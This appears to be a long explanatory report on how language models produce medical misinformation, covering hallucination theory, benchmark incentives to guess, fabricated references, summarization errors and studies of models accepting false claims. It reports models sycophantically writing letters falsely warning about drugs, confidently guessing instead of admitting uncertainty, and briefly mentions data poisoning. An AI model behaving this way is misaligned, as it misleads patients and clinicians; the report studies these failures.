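# Medical misinformation from language models: how it arises, how it is detected and measured, and what it does to trust in health AI

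## What counts as medical misinformation when a language model writes it

Medical misinformation is false or misleading health information, whatever the intention. For most of the internet's history people wrote it, but since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models (programs that write text in reply to a question or request) have written some of it too. Patients read the models' answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and in the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of US adults had used AI for health information or advice by March 2026. It also describes benefits, such as plain-language explanations at any hour for people with no doctor to ask.

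Some medical answers from language models are wrong. Calling an answer misinformation requires a standard of truth, and in medicine that standard is less settled than it looks. It also helps to know how the model produced the answer, because an answer can be false for different reasons and the remedy depends on the reason.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the run and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

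$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that followed. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It is about 0.1 if the probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers then adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 744 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens of training text for GLM-5, a 2026 model.

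The penalty does not measure whether a sentence is true. If the training text follows the words "the usual adult dose is" with the right figure nine times in ten and with a particular wrong figure the tenth time, the predictions with the lowest penalty give the wrong figure a probability of one in ten. Models get a great deal of medicine right because medical text is mostly right, and because a true figure tends to recur while errors vary. Their accuracy therefore depends on the text they are trained on. Sha and colleagues note that next-token prediction does not inherently guarantee factual consistency.

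After this stage, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore tune it, first on example answers and then on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. This improves accuracy when raters can tell which answer is accurate, but when they can't, they may well reward the one that sounds more confident.

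System instructions and retrieval also shape the answer when someone asks a question. System instructions are text that a chatbot's operator places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user, to set the tone, permitted subjects or sources. Retrieval means fetching documents while answering, so that the model can base its answer on them. This matters in medicine because recommendations change after training ends, and a model without the newer guidance will present the old guidance just as confidently, as DeVerna and colleagues point out. Retrieval makes the answer depend on the documents, so it does not guarantee that the answer is true.

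An audit, in which experts grade a deployed system's answers to a set of questions, describes the system as it was on the day of the test, because its answers can change afterward. America.gov, the chatbot that the US government launched on September 29, 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). On launch day, it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election based on federal assessments, which had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later, it declined to comment on past elections when asked the same question, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that an answer about grocery prices disappeared on the first afternoon and that such answers had returned by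 evening. Nobody outside the project knows what changed. An operator can produce such a change by editing the chatbot's instructions, without retraining it or notifying users, and could alter an answer about measles in the same way.

### Four terms and one patient

If a pregnant woman with a fever asks a chatbot whether she can take acetaminophen (Tylenol) and it answers that taking the drug during pregnancy causes autism, the answer is misinformation. Some studies have found an association and others have not, but none has proved that the drug causes autism, as PolitiFact reported after President Trump warned pregnant women against taking it.

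Suppose a seller of herbal fever remedies has a model write the same sentence into a hundred social media posts, even though the seller knows the evidence doesn't support it. This is disinformation, which is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Readers can't tell this from the sentence alone, because the difference is the seller's intent.

A hallucination is plausible content that a model produces without support in fact or in the source it was given. For example, a chatbot hallucinates if it backs a medical warning with a trial of 4,000 women that nobody ran.

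Omission means leaving out something the patient needed to be told or the clinician needed to do. The chatbot might correctly tell the woman that some studies link acetaminophen to autism, but not that other studies found no link or that an untreated fever can endanger her and the baby. Sha and colleagues single out omission and false reassurance as errors with lopsided consequences, since a missing warning can do much more harm than an unnecessary one, which may lead only to a visit to the doctor. Omissions are also hard to catch because the grader needs a list of what the answer should have contained.

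These terms overlap because they describe different things about an answer. A hallucination can be true. For example, if a model summarizes a hospital note and adds a penicillin allergy that the note doesn't mention, it has hallucinated, even if the patient happens to be allergic. Conversely, a model that copies a wrong dose from a web page passes on misinformation without hallucinating. DeVerna and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly, for any fluent, confident output that is incorrect or fabricated, which would include the copied dose. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two failures need different fixes. Giving a model documents can help if it invents doses, but not if it copies a wrong dose from one of them.

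### The standard of truth

Researchers who grade medical answers usually compare them with an outside authority rather than test the medical claims themselves. The authority may be a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method and weighs them together; a guideline, in which a professional body or health agency turns such evidence into advice; or the agreement of the physicians who do the grading. On most questions, such as whether antibiotics cure colds (they do not), these authorities agree and nobody disputes the grade.

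Medical evidence changes, however. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. In 2015 the LEAP trial found that feeding peanut to high-risk infants from their first year cut peanut allergy by about four fifths, and American guidelines reversed the advice two years later. The old advice, still respectable in 2005, is now misinformation. An answer should therefore be judged against the evidence available on the date it was given. A benchmark (a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule) will mark the correct answer wrong if its answer key predates a revision.

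Patients need the answer that is best supported when they ask, even though experts can be mistaken, as they were about peanuts in 2000. An answer that contradicts the experts now may turn out to be right, but a patient has no way to tell it from an ordinary error. A model that had recommended introducing peanuts early in 2005, without evidence, would have been right only by luck.

Guidelines also differ between countries. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, while the National Health Service in England invites women every three years from the age of 50. Both bodies know the same trials, but they differ over how many false alarms and unnecessary treatments are acceptable to prevent one death, and over what a public service should pay for. These are partly questions of value. Neither starting age is false, but a model would mislead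 a woman of 45 in Leeds if it told her that the health service will invite her for screening this year. It would also mislead if it presented either age as the settled view of medicine everywhere. A grader who knows only one country's guideline will wrongly mark answers that follow another country's as errors.

True statements that mislead a particular reader are harder still to classify. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to eliminate chloride from his diet. They report that, following its advice, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. It is true that bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, but saying so without a warning to a man planning his meals is dangerous. A fact-checker who assessed such an answer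 sentence by sentence would pass it. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody can establish whether ChatGPT wrote anything like this. The case is therefore poor evidence about which kind of error caused the harm, though it is good evidence that a person can come to harm after consulting a chatbot.

### When official advice departs from the consensus

Graders have often treated a national health agency as a stand-in for scientific consensus. That became unreliable in the United States in November 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. Larson (2025), a vaccine researcher who filed a complaint demanding the page's removal, quoted the agency's new position that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.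 TribLive's *Health Now* reported that the change contradicted the scientific conclusion and shocked health experts. Gounder, in *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience*, reported that the wording had not come from the agency's own vaccine or autism experts.

By the CDC's reasoning, it would not be evidence-based to deny that tap water causes autism, because no finite set of studies can rule out every possible effect, however small. Researchers can, however, look for an effect in large populations and put an upper limit on its size. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had not yet produced any evidence linking vaccines to autism, even as the president ordered changes to childhood vaccination.

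A change in medical advice is different from a false statement of fact. KFF Health News' *Readers Make Their Wish Lists, Checking Up on Health Care* reports that the CDC's vaccine advisers voted to end a 34-year-old recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. A chatbot that reports this vote is accurate, but it would be inaccurate if it inferred from the vote that the vaccine harms newborns.

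America.gov is a clear example of the problem, because its operators promise "simple answers only from official government sources" and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got both right and wrong answers. The chatbot's design is more instructive than these results, because a small test by one physician, in the first days of a system whose answers were already changing, cannot give a reliable error rate.

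If a user asks a model whether vaccines cause autism and retrieval brings up the CDC page in the wording that Larson quoted, an answer that repeats the page is faithful to its source. It contains no hallucination in the narrow sense, but it is misinformation by the standard of medical consensus. A plain "no" would be correct but would contradict the page. A grader who correctly scores against the official source will therefore give these two answers the opposite marks from a grader who correctly scores against the consensus.

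Official sources can also disagree with one another. In August 2026 Trump claimed that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. Legum found that, on its launch day, America.gov used CDC material to correct him: the agency issues guidance to clinicians and requires no such number, and combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases they cover. Tens of thousands of government sources contain years of evidence-based work, and a political decision may change only some of it. The quality of an answer then depends on which page the system fetches.

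The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Countering false and misleading claims about Tylenol and autism from the top* advises reporters to cite medical societies, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, on the ground that the federal health agencies are no longer reliable. Graders could do the same. A decent argument for this is that an agency's statements carried weight because they reported what a competent process had concluded, and they lose that weight when the agency's own experts had no part in the process. But graders may then pick whichever authority they already agree with. Checking several independent sources (systematic reviews, medical societies, the health agencies of other countries) limits this bias, and these sources agree on vaccines and autism. This will not satisfy someone who distrusts all of them, but if a study reports its authority and the date alongside its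 score, readers can at least see what it counted as wrong.

### Four routes to a false answer

The false sentence about acetaminophen could reach the pregnant woman in several ways. For example, the model may invent the sentence, or a trial that seems to support it, because the words are a probable continuation of the text and nothing checks whether they are true.

A user may supply the falsehood in her question. If she asks what to take instead, "since Tylenol causes autism," the model may accept the premise and answer without correcting it. In research that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes, even the most reliable chatbot accepted some fabricated claims as true.

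A model can also repeat a false claim from its training text or from a page that the system fetches. The claim may be there because of an honest error, outdated guidance or an official decision like the CDC's. Someone may also have planted it. DeVerna and colleagues describe adversaries who publish false claims on websites so that models absorb them in training, a practice known as data poisoning.

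Finally, a person may instruct a model to write the falsehood, as the seller of herbal remedies did. The model may then work as its user intends, at almost no cost per message. These routes can also combine. For example, one person's model writes a false page, and another company's chatbot retrieves it and shows the woman with the fever an answer that cites the page.

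## How models invent medical facts and references

A language model can write a false statement even if all its training text is true and nobody asks for a falsehood. It can give a precise but wrong dose for a drug that rarely appears in that text, or cite a trial that nobody ran. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

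### Facts without a pattern

The explanation compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Suppose there are $|E|$ plausible false statements and $|V|$ valid ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Half the statements in its test are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

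$\text{writing error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judging error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the real text, in total, for the statements above the threshold. Next-token training tends to make $\delta$ small.

The factor of two arises because false and valid statements each make up half of the judge's test, so an error on either kind counts in full toward the writing error but only by half toward the judging error. If the judge accepts a tenth of the false statements, the model gives each of those a probability above $1/|E|$, so it will write false statements at least a tenth of the time. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text, the model must put roughly a tenth of its probability on statements below that threshold. There are too few valid statements to account for much of that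 probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

If the model has never seen a person's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. The bound then puts the writing error above 99%, which is consistent with a randomly picked date being wrong 364 times in 365.

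The number of such gaps in a model depends on how often facts recur in its training text. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only next-token training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Such models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the text.

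Many medical facts, like birthdays, cannot be worked out from other facts, and some rarely appear in print. Thousands of documents cover metformin's place in treating type 2 diabetes, but the usual age of onset of a rare metabolic disease may appear in only two case reports. Models are prone to getting exact doses wrong for a similar reason. The standard adult dose of a common painkiller appears in many documents, but the dose of a seldom-used antifungal for a premature baby with failing kidneys appears in few, and several nearby numbers would look equally plausible. Models easily learn the format of a dose because it follows a regular pattern, so a wrong number comes with the right units.

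The theorem covers models only before developers tune them, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also concerns invented claims rather than copied ones. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source text could contain. By that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth about vaccines has not hallucinated.

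Current language models choose each token using all the preceding text that fits in their context window. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, wrongly attribute hallucination partly to models choosing each token from the previous one rather than the whole sequence. The theorem would also hold for a model that produced a whole paragraph at once instead of word by word.

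### Scoring that rewards a guess

Tuning teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so even a poor guess can't lower a model's score. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

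Guessing can score worse than abstaining if errors lose points. With a penalty of $L$ points for an error, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. At 20% confidence and a penalty of 3, that is $0.2 - 2.4 = -2.2$, so the model should abstain and score zero. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence with this penalty, and at 90% with a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

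Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much this can hide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on general subjects. The last three columns apply different penalties to those results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
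| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by not answering any questions, although neither was told about a penalty.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring models on accuracy discourages a remedy for hallucination. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. (Semantic entropy, a method for detecting hallucinations, builds on the same idea.) All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so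 a developer who adopted the remedy would rank lower on accuracy. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain where errors are serious.

The experiment confirms that the trade-off exists, but it doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to climb leaderboards. Three of the four researchers also did the work at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that spreads the blame across the field. But the pattern persists in newer models. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered a record 57% of questions correctly on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate must be a share of the questions the model did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only about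 6%.

No single penalty for wrong answers would suit all of medicine. A pharmacist checking an infant's dose wants the model to answer only if it is almost certain. But a man with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance even if a heart attack is unlikely, because failing to warn him is more dangerous than a false alarm.

### Invented references

Journal references follow a rigid format that is easy to imitate, but their contents are arbitrary and therefore hard to get right. The first studies found that ChatGPT often invented references. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya et al., 2023) examined 115 references from short medical papers written by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and found that 47% did not exist, 46% were real but contained mistakes, and only 7% were real and accurate.

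In a later experiment, published in November 2025 as *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have written far more about major depression than about the other two, so the theory predicts a difference in this direction, but three disorders are too few to establish a general rule.

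Free chatbots still made many errors when asked for references in 2026. De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, questioned ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity on March 24 and 25, without logging in. They asked in Italian for ten articles on each of three subjects (aflatoxin poisoning, hospital cleaning and vaccination against human papillomavirus) and repeated each request three times. Of the 360 references requested, 128 matched a real article in every detail. Of the other 232, the chatbots never supplied 87, and another 83 were books, websites or other things that were not articles. The remaining 62, about a third of the 190 articles supplied, did not exist or had at least one detail wrong.

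Grok supplied 71 exact matches out of 90 requests, ChatGPT 46, Perplexity 11 and Meta AI none. Perplexity did poorly even though it is a search product with access to the web. ChatGPT's references tended to be older, heavily cited papers, as one would expect if a model is most accurate on facts that appear often in its training data. De Caro and colleagues believe that the free services ran on older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The results therefore describe what an anonymous visitor got in March 2026 and are weak evidence about the best systems of that time.

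Some invented references now appear in the medical literature. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, an audit by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (summarized in the Monitor of KFF, a health policy research organization). The audit covered almost 2.5 million papers from an open-access archive, published between January 2023 and February 2026. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, the team's software compared the title in the paper with the title registered under that number. It then searched four databases for the mismatched references and classed a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) puts the software's precision at 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged were false alarms.

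The software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. The 12-fold rise cited in news reports refers instead to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and clinicians and guideline authors read reviews in place of the individual studies. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each tailored to the paper's narrow subject and credited to real urologists. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works.

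Language models are an obvious possible cause. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first chatbots would have come out, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also notes. But the study could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the alternatives the team raised, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts). Changes in which journals the archive indexes might also have contributed. These explanations can overlap, since a paper mill may well use a language model. The count is probably too low, because the audit skipped references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications its software missed.

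### Summaries of consultations, and transcripts

When a model summarizes a consultation, a grader can count inventions by checking whether the transcript supports each sentence of the summary, without consulting a clinical guideline. To count omissions, the grader checks whether the summary includes everything the patient or doctor said that belonged there.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, counted both inventions and omissions. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote 450 notes from transcripts of consultations, under 18 combinations of instructions and processing steps. Clinicians checked the notes sentence by sentence and found inventions in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%.

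With about 29 sentences in a note, those percentages come to an invented sentence in roughly two notes out of five, and there were almost four omissions per note. The clinicians classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. An invention was more likely to be dangerous, but omissions were so much more common that they produced 286 major errors, compared with 84 from inventions, so a hospital that checked only for invented content would miss most of the major errors.

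Doctors make such errors too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), physicians compared summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written each one. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, another 2023 model, contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in those by doctors. These totals include inventions, omissions and inaccuracies. The reviewers rated the two sets of summaries about equal in overall quality.

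*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper transcribed recorded interviews in 2023, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. They were more common in recordings with long silences, and therefore among speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Medical consultations also contain silences, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest. If a model then summarizes a transcript that contains an invented sentence, a grader can't detect the error by comparing the summary with the transcript, and has to check the recording.

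All these rates come from old models, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review published in November 2026, covered 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models. Their definitions of hallucination and their methods varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

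### What reduces invention

Developers have three main remedies: retrieval, reasoning (having the model work through a problem at length before it answers) and training the model to abstain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) allows a rough comparison of the first two. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, let each model browse the web, and measured the share of responses with at least one major false claim. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, and 22.0% for o3, which does. It was 11.6% for the newer gpt-5-main and 4.8% for its reasoning counterpart, gpt-5-thinking. Retrieval alone cannot explain the differences, because all four models could browse, and neither can reasoning alone, because o3 had the highest rate. Something else in the training of the newer models must account for much of the improvement.

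AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, which relays a later OpenAI system card, gives rates of 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 4.8% in the earlier card, so a model's rate depends on which conversations OpenAI picks and how it grades them. Rates from different cards can't be compared to show a trend.

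Retrieval helps most when a model lacks a fact that a good document contains. Kalai and colleagues observe that the incentive to guess remains if the search finds nothing useful. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that a model answering with retrieved documents gave many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8. On average, its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points. A doctor who used that confidence to decide which answers to check would miss many errors.

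Reasoning helps with facts that a model can work out. If a child weighs 18 kilograms and the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, a model that works step by step is more likely to arrive at 270 milligrams. But if it has the wrong figure per kilogram, it will get the wrong dose even when its arithmetic is correct. Reasoning might also help a model notice that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported in 2024 that its first reasoning models declined to answer more often than its other models. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of the time on the same test.

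The most direct way to reduce invention is for a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, though it then loses some correct answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's evaluations of factual knowledge subtract wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, abstains less often than its predecessor when answering from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Opus 5, answered confidently when it was in fact unsure.

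Models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on microbes that the researchers had made up, with "NA" allowed as an answer. The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%, depending on the model. Researchers are also trying to train models to follow a stated confidence threshold, such as "answer only if you are 90% sure." *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which models' behavior did not change with the threshold, and presents a method that makes it change. A hospital could then set a stricter threshold for questions about doses than for general questions about diet.

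Training aimed at medical facts also helps. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* tracks results on a medical hallucination test from February 2026. On that test, checking contradicted 4.68% of claims from the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M3 without such training and 2.45% with it. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 2.37%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports a larger drop in everyday use during 2026, with the share of health responses containing at least one flagged factual problem falling by 71% in two months. OpenAI gives no starting level, so the drop might be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. It puts the traffic at billions of messages a week, and at that volume even one flawed response in a thousand would mean more than a million flawed responses a week.

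## How models accept falsehoods put to them

A model that never invented anything could still give false answers if its input was false. A patient's question may assume something false, as when someone who has just found a small bump in an armpit asks for the best treatment for lymphoma. A user may request a falsehood, such as a letter that warns people against Tylenol and tells them to take acetaminophen instead, which is the same drug. The falsehood may also be in a document the model must use, such as a hospital discharge note that recommends cold milk for a bleeding esophagus.

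These cases call for different responses. The person with the bump needs to be told what it is likely to be, instead of an answer to the question they asked. The model should not write the letter about Tylenol for anyone. The discharge note is mostly sound, so the model has to use it but object to the one line that is wrong.

### Misconceptions in patients' questions

When a patient's question rests on a mistake, doctors learn to redirect the patient by correcting the mistake and then answering the question the patient needed to ask. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected examples for *MedRedFlag* from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. They had GPT-5 summarize the question each patient asked and, separately, the question the clinician answered. If the two differed substantially, the clinician had probably redirected the patient. This method flagged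 1,103 of 33,090 exchanges. A physician checked 300 of the flagged exchanges and rejected 7.

In one example, which the team altered to protect privacy, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin had stubbed her toe. The toe was red, she thought it had a splinter, and she asked how best to take it out. Foot infections are dangerous for people with diabetes, and the physicians on the team judged that she should go to an emergency department. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, although she had already said it was, and then explained how to remove it.

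Sambara and colleagues put 100 of the questions to five models and scored each response on whether it corrected a false assumption and whether it went along with one by giving the help it called for. GPT-5, released in August 2025, corrected false assumptions in 88 responses and went along with them in 73, so at least 61 responses did both. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, the figures were 78 and 60. The other three models, all freely downloadable, corrected false assumptions in 50 to 72 responses and went along with them in 74 to 80. Some corrections were also easy to miss. Physicians read ten of the GPT-5 responses that corrected the patient, and in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

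The scoring counts any instructions for removing the splinter against a model, even if the model also sends the woman to the emergency department, so 73% is not a rate of dangerous answers. The comparison also favors doctors, because the collection contains only questions that a clinician redirected. Nobody counted how often clinicians on the forum answered a misguided question without redirecting it.

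### Pressure to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trace it to tuning on human preferences, which rewards a model for being helpful and so for doing what the user asks. They asked five models to write persuasive letters about 50 drugs, some common and some rare. Each letter was to tell people that a drug had new side effects and that they should switch to its equivalent, which was the same drug under its brand or generic name.

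GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote all 50 letters. Llama3-8B wrote 47, and Llama3-70B wrote the fewest, 29. The same team had already found that these models match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why they wrote the letters. A medical exam would not have exposed the problem, because it would only have tested whether the models knew that the two names refer to the same drug.

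All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates don't describe current models. The experiment also tested only one form of pressure, a single instruction. A patient who dislikes an answer can dispute it over several messages, and these models might have accepted falsehoods more or less often under that kind of pressure.

### Invented details and clinical language

A user can mislead a model by accident, for instance by misremembering the name of a test. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, simulated this with 300 clinical queries that each contained one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* cites a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82%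 of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. These elaborations are hallucinations triggered by the user's own words. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, made no significant difference.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, counts this experiment among those that do not mimic real-world use, because the researchers deliberately misrepresented facts. The rates therefore measure how the models handled terms that do not exist, and a clinic could not use them to predict its own error rate.

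A larger study by several of the same researchers appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. It used more realistic material. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists real discharge notes with one false recommendation added (the cold milk advice was one), health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* and other reports give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

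The models accepted about a third of the false claims overall, including about 9% of those in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% of those in discharge notes. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because by Mount Sinai's account the notes and the Reddit posts carried different claims, although Live Science presents the gap as the effect of rewording the same claim. A model may have seen online rebuttals of many popular health myths in training, but no rebuttals exist for a recommendation that a researcher recently invented.

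The study also tested each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim. Accounts conflict on the appeal to authority. Live Science lists a senior clinician's endorsement among the framings that made models more skeptical, but *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a trade summary of the paper, reports that appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments raised acceptance in the pooled results. The trade summary is probably the better guide because it is more specific about the individual fallacies.

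Omar told Live Science that models have learned to distrust the tricks of internet arguments "but not the language of clinical documentation." Next-token training could produce this difference. On a forum, "everyone knows this works" often precedes a reply from someone who disagrees. The text that follows a discharge note, such as a prescription or a plan for the next visit, is rarely a rebuttal and usually relies on the note being correct. A model trained to predict such text will tend to continue from a clinical note as if it were correct. The study compared only the models' inputs and outputs, so its results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

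### MedMisBench

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) varied the content of a false claim and its apparent source separately. They started with 25,726 questions from five existing collections, which range from medical exams to the stages of a patient's care. They kept 10,932 multiple-choice questions that had a clear answer and left room for a believable falsehood.

For each question, a language model picked the most suitable of five kinds of false content. The researchers then chose one of three apparent sources at random: a patient, an authority (such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol), or no source. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true sentence for the correct answer option and a false one for each wrong option, producing 48,889 false sentences in all.

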